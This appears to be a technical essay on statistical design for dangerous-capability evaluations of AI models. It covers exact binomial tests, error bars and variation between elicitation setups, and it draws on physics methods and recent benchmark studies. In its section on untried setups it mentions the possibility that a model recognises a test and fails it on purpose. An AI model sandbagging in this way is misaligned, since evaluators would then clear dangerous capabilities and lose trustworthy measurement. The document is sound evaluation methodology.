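The statistical software company SAS demonstrates the effect with an airline testing whether a new schedule has reduced a 30 percent rate of late arrivals. SAS explains that the actual false positive rate of an exact test is usually below the target and varies with the sample size. When a larger sample lowers that rate, the test becomes stricter and can lose more power than the extra data adds. In the detection example, the false positive rate drops from 4.4 percent with seven trials to 0.6 percent with eight.

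An evaluator can therefore choose a number of trials just after a jump. For ruling out 10 percent, those numbers are 29, 46, 61 and 76. Someone with a budget for 60 trials should either pay for one more or run 46 and save the cost of the other 14.

### The exact Asimov significance

The three physicists propose a smoother measure, which they call the exact Asimov significance. It still uses the Asimov data set but calculates the p-value from the Poisson distribution instead of from Wilks's theorem. A Poisson tail is a sum over whole numbers, so it has no obvious meaning for 12.4 events. They replace the sum with incomplete gamma functions, which agree with it at whole numbers and vary smoothly in between.

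For pass-or-fail trials, the incomplete beta function, written *I*, does the same job. The following version is again an original derivation. The p-value for the expected number of successes, *np*₁, is

detection: *I* at *p*₀, with parameters *np*₁ and *n* − *np*₁ + 1;

rule-out: *I* at 1 − *p*₀, with parameters *n* − *np*₁ and *np*₁ + 1.

Spreadsheets and statistics packages include this function as the cumulative beta distribution. The planner increases *n* until the p-value falls to 0.05. The next table compares the result with the large-sample formula and with the power of the exact test.

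| Purpose | Large-sample formula | Exact Asimov | First reaches 50% power | Stays above 50% power from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect 20% against a 5% baseline | 10 | 14 | 14 | 19 |
| Rule out 10% when the truth is 2% | 27 | 44 | 29 | 46 |
| Rule out 1% when the truth is zero | 135 | 299 | 299 | 299 |

The exact Asimov method corrects most of the error and is exactly right when there are no successes. Its estimated sensitivity also never improves when the design gets worse, so it is better than the median for comparing designs. The physicists found that the older Asimov formulas lie near the upper edge of the median's sawtooth curve, so they are optimistic in general, not just in unlucky cases.

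Smoothing can lead to a poor choice of sample size, though. The method recommends 44 trials for the second design, near the bottom of a tooth, where the power is only 41 percent. Two more trials would raise it to 77 percent. A collider experiment usually collects data continuously and can't choose its expected counts so finely, but an evaluator can choose the exact number of trials. The final choice should therefore be based on the exact power for that number.

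### How quickly the formula improves

Cowan and colleagues tested their approximations by simulation and found them accurate at fairly low counts. In one test, they calculated the true significance of a result that the large-sample formula puts at 4, for a range of background levels and with a control sample as large as the main one. The formula was within 10 percent of the true value when the expected background exceeded about four events, and too low when there was less background. The Asimov data set also predicted the median of the test statistic very well, except when the signal and background were both very small. They point out that physicists can always use simulation for very small samples.

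These results do not conflict with the failures above, because the evaluations are much smaller. With ten trials and a 5 percent baseline, the expected background is half a success. Raising it to four would take 80 trials, or 400 with a 1 percent baseline.

Planning for higher power requires more trials, which also improves the approximation. The next table shows the power that the exact test achieves with the number of trials the formula gives for each planned level of power.

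| Power planned with the formula | Detect 20% against 5% | Rule out 10% when the truth is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 trials, 32% | 27 trials, 0% |
| 80% | 23 trials, 70% | 61 trials, 88% |
| 90% | 31 trials, 77% | 84 trials, 91% |
| 95% | 39 trials, 91% | 106 trials, 98% |

The shortfall soon disappears for the rule-out design. At 80 percent power the formula happens to give 61 trials, the number at which the true power first passes 80 percent, and the power stays above 80 percent after that. The detection design continues to fall short, by 4 to 13 percentage points. It first reaches 80 percent power at 27 trials, rather than the 23 the formula gives, and stays above that level only from 33 trials onward.

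The formula still slightly overstates the power of larger detection tests. It gives 150 trials for detecting a 10 percent rate against a 5 percent baseline with 80 percent power. The exact power with 150 trials is 75 percent, even though a harmless model would succeed 7.5 times on average.

A mixture of tasks can make the formula more accurate. For the earlier example with ten easy tasks and ten hard ones, the formula gave a median significance of 3.00. The exact value, found by ranking every possible result by its likelihood ratio and adding up the probabilities, is 2.93. The error is small even though a harmless model would succeed on only 0.1 of the hard tasks on average, because the easy tasks break up the big jumps between one hard success and the next and make the distribution much smoother.

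### Corrections for small counts

Canonero and Cowan offer a way to keep a simple formula and still get accurate answers at small counts. They separate two sources of error. One is the large-sample approximation itself. The other arises because a smooth curve passes through the middle of each jump in a distribution of whole numbers, so it approximates a "mid p-value", which includes only half the probability of the observed count rather than all of it, as the conventional p-value does.

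For the first error, they use a statistic developed by the statistician Ole Barndorff-Nielsen. Let *r* be the square root of the usual likelihood-ratio statistic, with a positive sign for an excess and a negative sign for a shortfall. The corrected value is

*r** = *r* + (1/*r*) ln(*u*/*r*),

where *u* is a second measure of the distance between the data and the tested hypothesis. In a large sample *u* and *r* are nearly equal, so the logarithm is close to zero and the correction disappears. For the second error, they subtract half an event from the observed count before calculating *r**.

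Their formulas are for Poisson counts. The standard binomial equivalent, with *p̂* as the observed proportion of successes, is

*u* = √(*np̂*(1 − *p̂*)) × [ln(*p̂*/(1 − *p̂*)) − ln(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀))].

A detection test subtracts half a success before calculating *p̂*, and a rule-out test adds half a success. The table applies these adjustments to some of the earlier results.

| Result | Tested rate | Z, large-sample formula | Z, with both corrections | Z, exact |
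|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 successes in 10 | 5% | 1.67 | 1.31 | 1.36 |
| 4 successes in 20 | 5% | 2.36 | 2.10 | 2.15 |
| 0 successes in 29 | 10% | 2.47 | 1.62 | 1.67 |
| 0 successes in 135 | 1% | 1.65 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 0 successes in 299 | 1% | 2.45 | 1.60 | 1.65 |

The corrected values are all conservative and within 0.06 of the exact ones. This agrees with Canonero and Cowan's finding that the corrections work for expected counts as low as one when the background is known.

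Both corrections are necessary. Applying only the first to two successes in ten trials raises the significance from 1.67 to 1.77, further from the exact value of 1.36. Canonero and Cowan saw the same thing in their example and explain that *r** alone accurately approximates the wrong p-value.

An evaluator with a measured baseline can use only the first correction, because the data then consist of two counts, one for each model, and there is no unique way to shift a pair of counts by half a step. Canonero and Cowan find that the first correction still helps when both expected counts are small. It becomes less accurate when the baseline is well measured but the new model has few expected successes, which is likely when an evaluator has tested an older model many times.

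The corrections also apply only to the significance of a given result. The Asimov data set still only approximates the median experiment, so a planner who uses the corrected formula can end up with a design at a low point of the sawtooth.

### Error bars in small language-model evaluations

Reports on language models often give a score with an error bar based on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. For pass-or-fail trials, the usual 95 percent interval is *p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*). Bowyer and colleagues measured how often such intervals contain the true success rate. They drew 100 success rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 in total.

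With 100 questions, the 95 percent intervals contained the true rate 92.5 percent of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. The bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly resamples the observed results, also gave intervals that were too narrow.

These averages include many success rates near 50 percent, where the normal approximation works best, so they understate the problem for rare successes. Suppose a model's true rate is 1 percent and an evaluator runs 100 trials. The model fails every trial in 37 percent of such evaluations. The estimated standard error is then zero, and the interval contains only zero. Under the binomial distribution, the supposed 95 percent interval contains the true rate only 63 percent of the time.

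Bowyer and colleagues also found collapsed intervals in real results, including those from a 20-question tool-use benchmark. They compared three alternatives. The Wilson interval also uses a normal approximation, but it calculates the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed one. The Clopper–Pearson interval inverts the exact binomial test. The Bayesian interval treats all success rates as equally likely at first, then updates on the data. After 20 failures in 20 trials, the 95 percent intervals extend up to 16.1 percent for the Wilson and Bayesian methods and 16.8 percent for Clopper–Pearson. An interval based on Wilks's theorem would extend only to 9.2 percent, which avoids the collapse but is still much too narrow.

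For general use, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval because Clopper–Pearson intervals are usually wider than necessary. A safety claim based on zero successes calls for more caution, because the one-sided Wilson limit falls to 1 percent after 268 trials, when the exact p-value is still 0.068. The Bayesian limit requires 298 trials and the exact test 299. An evaluator who has promised to clear a dangerous model no more than 5 percent of the time should use the exact test, since it is the only one of the three that guarantees this.

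### When the formula is usable

Medical researchers have a similar problem in phase II trials, which are small studies that look for early signs that a treatment works. A'Hern (2001), in *Sample size tables for exact single-stage phase II designs*, replaced an older method based on the normal approximation with exact binomial tables. Under the older method, researchers could accept the higher success rate even though the trial's confidence interval still included the lower rate they meant to reject. Krishnamoorthy and Peng, in *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods*, also tabulate the sample sizes that give a binomial test 80 percent power.

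An evaluator with identical tasks and a known threshold has little reason to rely on the large-sample formula for the final number of trials, because a computer can do the exact calculation in a fraction of a second. The formula is still a convenient way to find a starting point, and the evaluator can then check nearby numbers for the next jump in power. If the plan depends on seeing no successes, even the starting point should come from the exact rule, which gives a number of trials of about three divided by the rate to rule out.

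The formula is more valuable when tasks differ in difficulty or the evaluator has to measure the baseline, because exact calculations are harder in those cases. Canonero and Cowan consider it reasonably good when the expected numbers of signal and background events are each "at least a few". For a detection test, that means a harmless model should be expected to succeed at least a few times, and a dangerous one at least a few times more than that. If the baseline is 1 percent, it takes 300 trials to expect three successes from a harmless model. When fewer successes are expected, the evaluator can still use the formula to compare designs but should simulate the chosen one a few thousand times before settling on the number of trials. At a 5 percent cutoff the simulation takes little compute, because it does not have to reproduce the one-in-3.5-million results that led physicists to look for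 a formula.

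## Can variation between elicitation setups be treated as a nuisance parameter?

The calculations so far have assumed a single elicitation setup, but an evaluator who finds a 10 percent success rate with one set of prompts and tools might find 5 percent with another and 15 percent with a third. Physicists would normally handle such an unknown with a nuisance parameter. For an evaluator, the natural choice is the amount by which the success rate varies between setups.

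Adding this parameter changes the rate being tested into an average over some class of setups, such as those a competent team could build in a week. An attacker would look for the best setup and might find one that no evaluator tried, so the average alone is not enough to determine whether a model is safe.

### The variance of an average over setups

Suppose an evaluator builds *J* setups and runs *m* trials with each. The setups' true success rates have an average of *p* and a standard deviation of τ_e. (This has nothing to do with the physicists' τ, the relative size of a control sample.) The evaluator estimates *p* by the overall proportion of successes, which has a variance of

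τ_e²/*J* + (*p*(1 − *p*) − τ_e²)/(*Jm*).

The first term comes from trying only some of the possible setups. The second comes from random variation between trials within each setup, and only this term shrinks when the evaluator runs more trials per setup.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the same formula for tasks, whose success rates vary because some are harder than others. They simulate 20 tasks with 20 attempts each and get an average success rate of 48 percent. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Accounting for which attempts share a task gives 7.3 points, almost three times as much. The same algebra applies when setups replace tasks.

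The next table applies the formula to an average rate of 10 percent and a τ_e of 5 percentage points. All figures are in percentage points.

| Design | Error from setups | Error from trials | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 setup, 100 trials | 5.0 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| 5 setups, 20 trials each | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 20 setups, 5 trials each | 1.1 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 setups, 1 trial each | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
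| 5 setups, unlimited trials | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |

The ordinary binomial formula gives 3.0 points for any design with 100 trials, which is correct only when every trial uses a new setup. With five setups of 20 trials each, the 100 trials give about as much precision as 65 independent ones.

The formula assumes that the setups are independent draws from a population. Milletarì and Kundu warn that deliberately selected or related tasks may need a different model, and that extra attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Setups are even less like random draws than tasks are, because engineers usually develop one setup by improving another. Five versions of the same program may therefore provide little more information than one.

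### How many trials should each setup get?

For a fixed number of trials, using more setups is always better, but each setup takes time to build. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, notes that the evaluation group METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the supporting software, or scaffold, for two of the models in one study.

Milletarì and Kundu leave the division of the budget to future work, but survey statisticians have long had a formula for it. If building a setup costs as much as *c* trials, the variance for a given budget is lowest when

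*m* = √(*c* × (*p*(1 − *p*) − τ_e²)/τ_e²).

In the example, the fraction under the root is 35. A setup that costs as much to build as ten trials should therefore get about 19 trials, so five setups of 20 trials each are close to ideal. Ten setups of five trials each would cost the same but raise the standard error from 3.7 to 4.5 points. If a setup costs as much to build as 1,000 trials, it should get about 187 trials.

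An evaluator could easily produce hundreds of setups by rewording the prompt, but these would show only how much the success rate varies with wording. If changing the scaffold affects the success rate more than rewording does, the resulting τ_e would be too small.

### A limit that more trials cannot overcome

Physicists know this kind of limit from searches with an uncertain background. In the shorter formula that Canonero and Cowan justify, *s*/√(*b* + σ_b²), more data always helps if the background error σ_b comes from a control sample that grows with the main one. The limit appears when the uncertainty is instead a fixed fraction of the background, for example because a simulation is only accurate to 5 percent.

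Suppose a search expects 10 signal events and 100 background events, with a background uncertainty of 5 percent. The formula gives a significance of 0.89. Ten times as much data raises it to 1.69, and a hundred times as much to 1.96. It can never exceed 2, because with more data it approaches the ratio of the signal, which is 10 percent of the background, to the background uncertainty of 5 percent.

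In an evaluation, the corresponding limit is the gap between the two rates divided by τ_e/√*J*. If τ_e is 5 points and the evaluator wants to distinguish a true average of 10 percent from a dangerous one of 15 percent, the limit is √*J*. With two setups, the median significance can't exceed 1.41 however many trials the evaluator runs, which is below the usual cutoff of 1.64. Three setups can just exceed the cutoff. For 80 percent power, the evaluator needs at least seven setups, and more if the number of trials is limited.

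Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found this limit in real data. They analysed 22 AI agent benchmarks and estimated how much of the variation in results came from models, tasks, scaffolds and combinations of these. Nine of the benchmarks came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which has only two or three scaffolds for each. Hardy and colleagues calculated how reliably each benchmark ranks the underlying models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding unlimited similar tasks would raise this reliability by at most about 0.10. For Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

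Those figures concern rankings, which do not change if a scaffold raises every model's score equally. A dangerous-capability threshold is an absolute success rate, so an evaluator has to count that shared effect as error too. Hardy and colleagues report that absolute scores are substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

### The right expected data set for grouped trials

To calculate the sensitivity of a design with several setups, the planner needs an Asimov data set that includes the variation between them. If there are five setups of 20 trials each and the average success rate is 10 percent, giving every setup exactly two successes is an easy mistake. Two is the expected number for each setup, but identical counts leave out the variation between setups.

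A fit to five identical scores gives a τ_e of zero, meaning no variation between setups, although the planner assumed 5 points. By definition, fitting an Asimov data set must return the assumed parameters, so five identical scores are not an Asimov data set.

The solution is to take each possible score from 0 to 20 and set the number of setups with that score to its expected value out of five. This requires a distribution for the setups' true rates. A common choice is the beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and can have any mean and standard deviation possible on that range. Combined with binomial trials, it gives the beta-binomial distribution. Buran and Čadek's *Benchmarks as Random Variables* found that repeated evaluations often vary more than the binomial distribution predicts, and that a beta-binomial model fitted their two benchmarks markedly better. In the example,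 the beta distribution has parameters 3.5 and 31.5.

| Successes in 20 trials | Mistaken data set | Expected setups if τ_e is zero | Expected setups if τ_e is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.35 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.43 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 5 or more | 0 | 0.22 | 0.41 |

Fitting the last column returns the correct average of 10 percent and τ_e of 5 points. The problem did not come up earlier because the log-likelihood for independent trials is linear in the number of successes, so using the average count gives the same result as averaging over all possible counts. The beta-binomial log-likelihood is not linear in the count, so the two results differ.

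The median significance has the same form as before:

median Z = √(2*J* × KL),

where KL now compares the probabilities of all possible scores for one setup under the assumed rate and under the tested rate. If τ_e is unknown, the planner chooses the value of τ_e under the tested rate that makes KL as small as possible. This is the usual refitting of a nuisance parameter.

Suppose the evaluator wants to rule out an average rate of 20 percent when the true average is 10 percent. The next table gives the median significance for two designs with 100 trials each.

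| Treatment of τ_e | 5 setups of 20 trials | 20 setups of 5 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Known to be 5 points | 2.46 | 2.65 |
| Unknown, fitted to the data | 1.68 | 2.28 |

Variation between setups reduces power only modestly when the evaluator knows its size, τ_e, but much more when τ_e is unknown. With five setups, the approximate power is 86 percent if the evaluator ignores the variation and 51 percent if τ_e is unknown. Low scores could mean that the model's average rate is below 20 percent, but they could also mean that setups vary enormously and the evaluator happened to build five poor ones. The fit under the 20 percent hypothesis raises τ_e to about 15 points to allow for this second possibility. Building twenty poor setups by chance is less plausible, so spreading the trials over more setups preserves more of the power.

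The mistaken data set would have hidden most of this problem. With τ_e fitted freely, it gives the five-setup design a significance of 2.53 instead of 1.68.

These results assume many setups, so they may be inaccurate with only five. As with rare successes, a planner should simulate the chosen design before relying on its calculated power.

### What could serve as the control measurement?

Knowing τ_e in advance would raise the significance of the five-setup design from 1.68 to as much as 2.46. Physicists would estimate it with a control measurement. An evaluator could similarly run the same setups on an older model, estimate τ_e from the results, and multiply the likelihood by a term that penalises values far from that estimate. This works only if the new model's success rate varies between setups about as much as the older one's.

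Starace measured this variation for five models on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Each model attempted every question three times with each of three scaffolds. The first had the model alternate between reasoning and acting in a simple loop, the second split the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third had the model write a complete plan before starting.

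The next table gives results for the harder of two levels and excludes attempts affected by a software fault. The standard deviations are calculated from Starace's scores. The last column converts each one to the equivalent for a model with an average success rate of 10 percent, assuming that a change of setup shifts the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by the same amount at any success rate.

| Model | Scores with the three scaffolds | Standard deviation, points | Equivalent at a 10% rate, points |
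|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31%, 51%, 25% | 14 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52%, 74%, 71% | 12 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56%, 84%, 82% | 16 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69%, 75%, 86% | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76%, 78%, 82% | 3 | 2 |

The assumed τ_e of 5 points is therefore realistic, at least for a choice among scaffolds like these. A planner who applied Opus's 16 points to a model with a 10 percent success rate without converting them would assume far too much variation.

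Borrowing from an older model of the same family may not be safe either. Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold did shrink from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus, but on the harder ones Opus had the largest gap of all, 28 points. The scaffolds also ranked differently across models, with the plan-first scaffold the worst of the three for Haiku and the best for Gemini.

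Some of the variation may come from differences in tools. The simple loop had a web browser where the other two scaffolds had a search tool, and it lacked their text editor. Tools are part of the elicitation setup, so these differences matter less for estimating τ_e than for deciding which scaffold is better. But a planner whose setups all use the same tools should expect less variation. Opus's scores with the two scaffolds that shared tools differed by only about one point.

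Small studies can also make τ_e look larger than it is. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models with four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. The difference between the best and worst scaffold was 20 points for two of the models and 27 points for GPT-4o, but none of these differences was statistically significant. If four identical scaffolds each had 15 independent trials and a 60 percent success rate, the best and worst would differ by about 26 points on average by chance alone. Using the same tasks for every scaffold reduces this noise, and one scaffold was the worst for all three models, so the differences are probably not all due to chance. An evaluator who took τ_e from such a study would still have to subtract the part due to chance variation between trials.

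A τ_e estimated from benchmark scores is likely to be too small for an evaluation that uses one or two tasks. Hardy and colleagues found that scaffolds often change which tasks a model solves without changing its overall score much, so averaging over a whole benchmark cancels some of a scaffold's effects on individual tasks.

### Estimating the variation with HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the UK AI Security Institute's statistical framework and software for data with this kind of structure. It uses hierarchical Bayesian models, in which trials belong to tasks, tasks belong to subject areas, and so on. In the model, each group has its own success rate, drawn from a distribution shared by the groups at that level. The estimate for a group with little data therefore moves toward the average of the others, an effect statisticians call partial pooling.

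In one example, the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* tested four models on GAIA's 165 tasks, with about ten attempts per task, and varied elicitation by changing how much two of the models reasoned before answering. This produced 11,650 attempts. Most tasks had a success rate of either zero or 100 percent, so a beta-binomial model suited the results better than a binomial one. The paper's summary reports that more reasoning improved the performance of some models but not all.

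If a model with a given setup always solves a task or never does, repeating the task gives almost no new information. The evaluator would do better to spend the money on other tasks or setups.

A Bayesian analysis needs a prior for each parameter, which is a distribution that expresses what the evaluator believes about the parameter before seeing the data. Luettgau and colleagues suggest basing priors on experience with similar evaluations or with models from the same family or developer. The prior for τ_e could therefore serve as the control measurement. For parameters of this type, Luettgau and colleagues use half-normal distributions. A half-normal distribution is the right half of a bell curve centred on zero, and its scale reflects how much variation the evaluator considers plausible.

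The scale of the prior on τ_e needs to be chosen carefully. Luettgau and colleagues set the scale to 0.1 in log-odds in several places, including for variation between subject areas. If an evaluator used the same prior for setups, it would put 95 percent probability on a τ_e below about 2 percentage points for a model with a 10 percent success rate. Four of the five models in Starace's data exceed that, and results from only a few setups would not easily outweigh the prior. A scale of 0.5, which Luettgau and colleagues use for differences between models, would raise the limit to about 9 points.

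Some evidence suggests that hierarchical models work well with little data. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares them with the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of trials. On an agentic benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. But stable estimates can be wrong if the prior is wrong, so an evaluator should repeat the analysis with several priors and report any that would change the decision.

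### How uncertain is the uncertainty?

An estimate of τ_e based on three scaffolds could easily be off by half. For normally distributed values, the relative error of a standard deviation estimated from *n* observations is about 1/√(2(*n* − 1)), which is 50 percent for three observations and still 35 percent for five.

Physicists have a similar difficulty when they assign an uncertainty to a measurement and do not fully trust the number they assigned. Canonero, Brazzale and Cowan (2023), in *Higher-order asymptotic corrections and their application to the Gamma Variance Model*, describe a way to include such "errors on errors" in the likelihood. The Gamma Variance Model lets the true variance of a measurement vary in the fit, and treats the variance that the physicist assigned as an observation from a gamma distribution, which takes only positive values. A parameter ε represents the approximate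 relative error of the assigned standard deviation. The model then behaves like an analysis with an effective sample size of

*n* = 1 + 1/(2ε²).

For an ε of 0.5 this gives three, the number of scaffolds that would produce such an error.

To see the effect, suppose that an evaluator has run so many trials that nearly all the remaining error comes from differences between setups. The observed average is *d* estimated standard errors below the dangerous rate. If the evaluator knew τ_e exactly, the significance would simply be *d*. Refitting the variance in the Gamma Variance Model instead gives

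Z = √((1 + 1/(2ε²)) × ln(1 + 2ε²*d*²)).

With *d* = 3 and ε = 0.5, the significance drops from 3 to 2.26. Even this is too optimistic, because the formula still relies on Wilks's large-sample theory and the effective sample is only three. In this simple case, Student's *t* distribution, which accounts for estimating a standard deviation from a few observations, gives an exact answer of Z = 1.67, barely enough to rule out the dangerous rate. For more complicated cases, Canonero and colleagues use the Barndorff-Nielsen correction, among others, to get accurate p-values without simulation.

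Data from more earlier models would reduce ε, but only by a limited amount. If each of Starace's five models had used a different set of three scaffolds, and all five had the same true τ_e, the combined estimate would have an ε of 0.22, and the exact significance in the example would be 2.48. But all the models used the same three scaffolds, so the data contain less information about other setups than this calculation assumes. To estimate how much setups vary in general, a developer should collect results from many different setups, not just from many models.

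### When the setups appear not to vary

A standard deviation cannot be negative, so a τ_e of zero is at the edge of the allowed range. With few setups, the best fit is often exactly zero. In the example with a true τ_e of 5 points, the results from five setups of 20 trials each will differ by no more than chance would explain in roughly 40 percent of evaluations, and the fit will then return zero. Dividing the same 100 trials among 20 setups hardly changes this percentage.

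An evaluator who assumed that zero was correct would report a standard error of about 3.0 points when the correct figure is 3.7. A significance test would not prevent the mistake, because with so few setups it has little power to detect the variation. Large-sample theory and a simulation based on the fitted value would not prevent it either, for the same reasons that they fail when the fitted success rate is zero.

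A Bayesian estimate avoids setting τ_e to exactly zero by averaging over its plausible values. Hardy and colleagues chose this approach because variance estimates from so few scaffolds are unstable. An evaluator who prefers the physicists' method can keep the constraint from earlier models in the likelihood, so that the fit doesn't discard the variation when the current data show none.

Before testing, the planner can also make the standard error depend less on τ_e by spreading the same number of trials over more setups. In Starace's data, τ_e ranges from about 2 to 7 points at a 10 percent success rate. Over that range, the standard error is between 3.1 and 4.3 points with five setups of 20 trials, and between 3.0 and 3.3 points with 20 setups of five trials.

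## What if the best elicitation setup is never tried?

Even a precise average success rate across setups does not put an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve with the best one. An ordinary nuisance parameter describes this gap poorly because it allows for errors in both directions, such as a physicist's background being higher or lower than estimated, while weak elicitation can only lower the measured success rate.

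### An error in one direction

An evaluator could try to put this shortfall into the likelihood. The following extension is original, like the earlier ones. Let *p* be the success rate with the evaluator's setup and *p** the rate with the best setup. Suppose that the best setup multiplies the odds of success by an unknown factor *g*:

*p**/(1 − *p**) = *g* × *p*/(1 − *p*), with *g* ≥ 1.

The trials provide information only about *p*. A detection test checks whether *p** could be as low as a harmless 5 percent. If the model succeeded in 20 percent of its trials, no permitted value of *g* helps to reconcile that result with a *p** of 5 percent, so the best fit is *g* = 1 and the significance is unchanged.

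A rule-out test checks whether *p** could be as high as 20 percent. If the model succeeded in 5 percent of its trials, a *g* of 4.75 makes that result fit a *p** of 20 percent exactly. The profile likelihood ratio is then 1 and the significance is zero, whether the evaluator ran 20 trials or 20,000. An unlimited *g* therefore leaves a rule-out test with no power to clear any model, although it does not weaken a detection test.

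This is Barnett and Thiergart's objection in mathematical form. An evaluator who leaves *g* out assumes that it equals 1, and any resulting error is, in the words of Cowan and colleagues, "not quantified by the statistical method". Fitting the variation between setups does not remove the problem, because the evaluator can fit only the setups that somebody has built. Barnett and Thiergart also consider it possible that a model could recognise a test and fail it on purpose, which would lower the measured rate in the same way.

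### When good setups are rare

Suppose a model succeeds 30 percent of the time with one setup in ten and almost never with the rest, for an average success rate of about 3 percent. An evaluator who picks five setups at random has a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of missing every good one, in which case the model fails nearly every trial. After 100 straight failures, the exact test rules out rates above 3 percent. More trials with the same setups would lower that limit, but a user with a good setup would still succeed 30 percent of the time.

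If each setup has a 10 percent chance of being good, the evaluator needs 29 of them for a 95 percent chance of including at least one good one. By the same calculation, it takes 29 failed trials to rule out a 10 percent success rate at 95 percent confidence, because each setup can be treated as a trial.

The next table gives the chance of a clean sheet for several designs, assuming that the poor setups never succeed.

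| Design | Includes no good setup | Every trial fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5 setups, 20 trials each | 59% | 59% |
| 10 setups, 10 trials each | 35% | 36% |
| 20 setups, 5 trials each | 12% | 18% |
| 100 setups, 1 trial each | below 0.01% | 5% |
| 5 setups, unlimited trials | 59% | 59% |

Spreading the trials over more setups helps much more here than it did when the goal was to estimate an average. A single success in the fourth design would be weak evidence of how good that setup is, but the evaluator could follow it up with more trials. The obstacle is the time needed to build the setups. At one week of engineering each, 29 setups would take one engineer more than half a year.

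### What larger token budgets reveal

These rates are invented, but real evaluations also miss a lot. The most direct evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and concerns how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) each attempt may use. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests AISI ran alongside Irregular, a company that also evaluates models' hacking ability. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI also gave the models a tool that compressed the record of earlier steps, so they could continue after filling their working memory.

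Recent models solved more tasks with token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. An attempt at the full budget cost about $10 on average, so a serious attacker could easily afford it.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account, with hacking data from ten models on 71 tasks and five attempts per task. All ten models' success rates were still rising at the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI found that the performance of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a separate simulated network attack was still rising at 100 million tokens.

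Newer models gain more from a larger token budget than older ones do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the gain by the length of the tasks a model can solve, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The best models could solve hacking tasks of about 2 hours with 80 percent reliability when given 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about 14 hours when given 50 million.

McFadyen and colleagues count a task as solved from the first correct answer onward, so the success rate they measure cannot fall as the token budget grows. In the hacking tests, the model also learned whether each answer was right and could keep trying. This feedback is realistic for hacking, since an attacker can usually see whether an exploit worked, but it also affects scores on other tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, allowing repeated answers raised the score by 25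 percentage points with feedback and 9 without it. On some benchmarks, larger token budgets barely raise scores. Nearly doubling an already large budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, added 0.3 points, and a budget hundreds of times larger than usual added about as little on the medical benchmark HealthBench.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with a budget of 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. Suppose a 20 percent success rate is dangerous and the evaluator tests at the smaller budget. The 40-trial rule-out test would clear this model 86 percent of the time, and a 100-trial test 99.9 percent of the time. Extra trials make this error more likely because they measure the 5 percent rate more precisely, even though the model can reach 30 percent.

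### Gains from better scaffolds

The choice of scaffold can matter as much as the number of tokens. Starace cites a study in which stronger elicitation raised Claude Sonnet 3.5's score on a programming benchmark from 33 to 62.2 percent. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), the best scaffold corrected 1,717 of a model's errors and made 105 correct answers wrong. The top scaffolds together corrected 97 percent of the original errors, more than any one did alone. A user who could tell which scaffold suited each task would therefore outperform every setup in the study.

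These gains don't always appear. METR (2026) compared its general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the products that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. When METR resampled its results, Claude Code beat the general-purpose scaffold in 50.7 percent of samples and Codex did so in 14.5 percent, so neither product had a clear advantage. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its score. METR used software tasks and models from 2025, so this is weak evidence about hacking by newer models, but it suggests that a competent generic setup sometimes achieves most of the performance a model can reach.

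### False alarms from picking the best setup

An evaluator who responds by trying many setups and reporting the best one risks the opposite error, a false alarm caused by the look-elsewhere effect. Testing ten setups, like testing ten kinds of task, can give a harmless model up to a 40 percent chance of a false alarm. With 20 trials per setup and a 5 percent baseline, the chance is 15 percent, because the cutoff of four successes is stricter than it needs to be. The best score is misleading even without a false alarm. In 54 percent of such evaluations, at least one setup scores 15 percent or more, three times the true rate.

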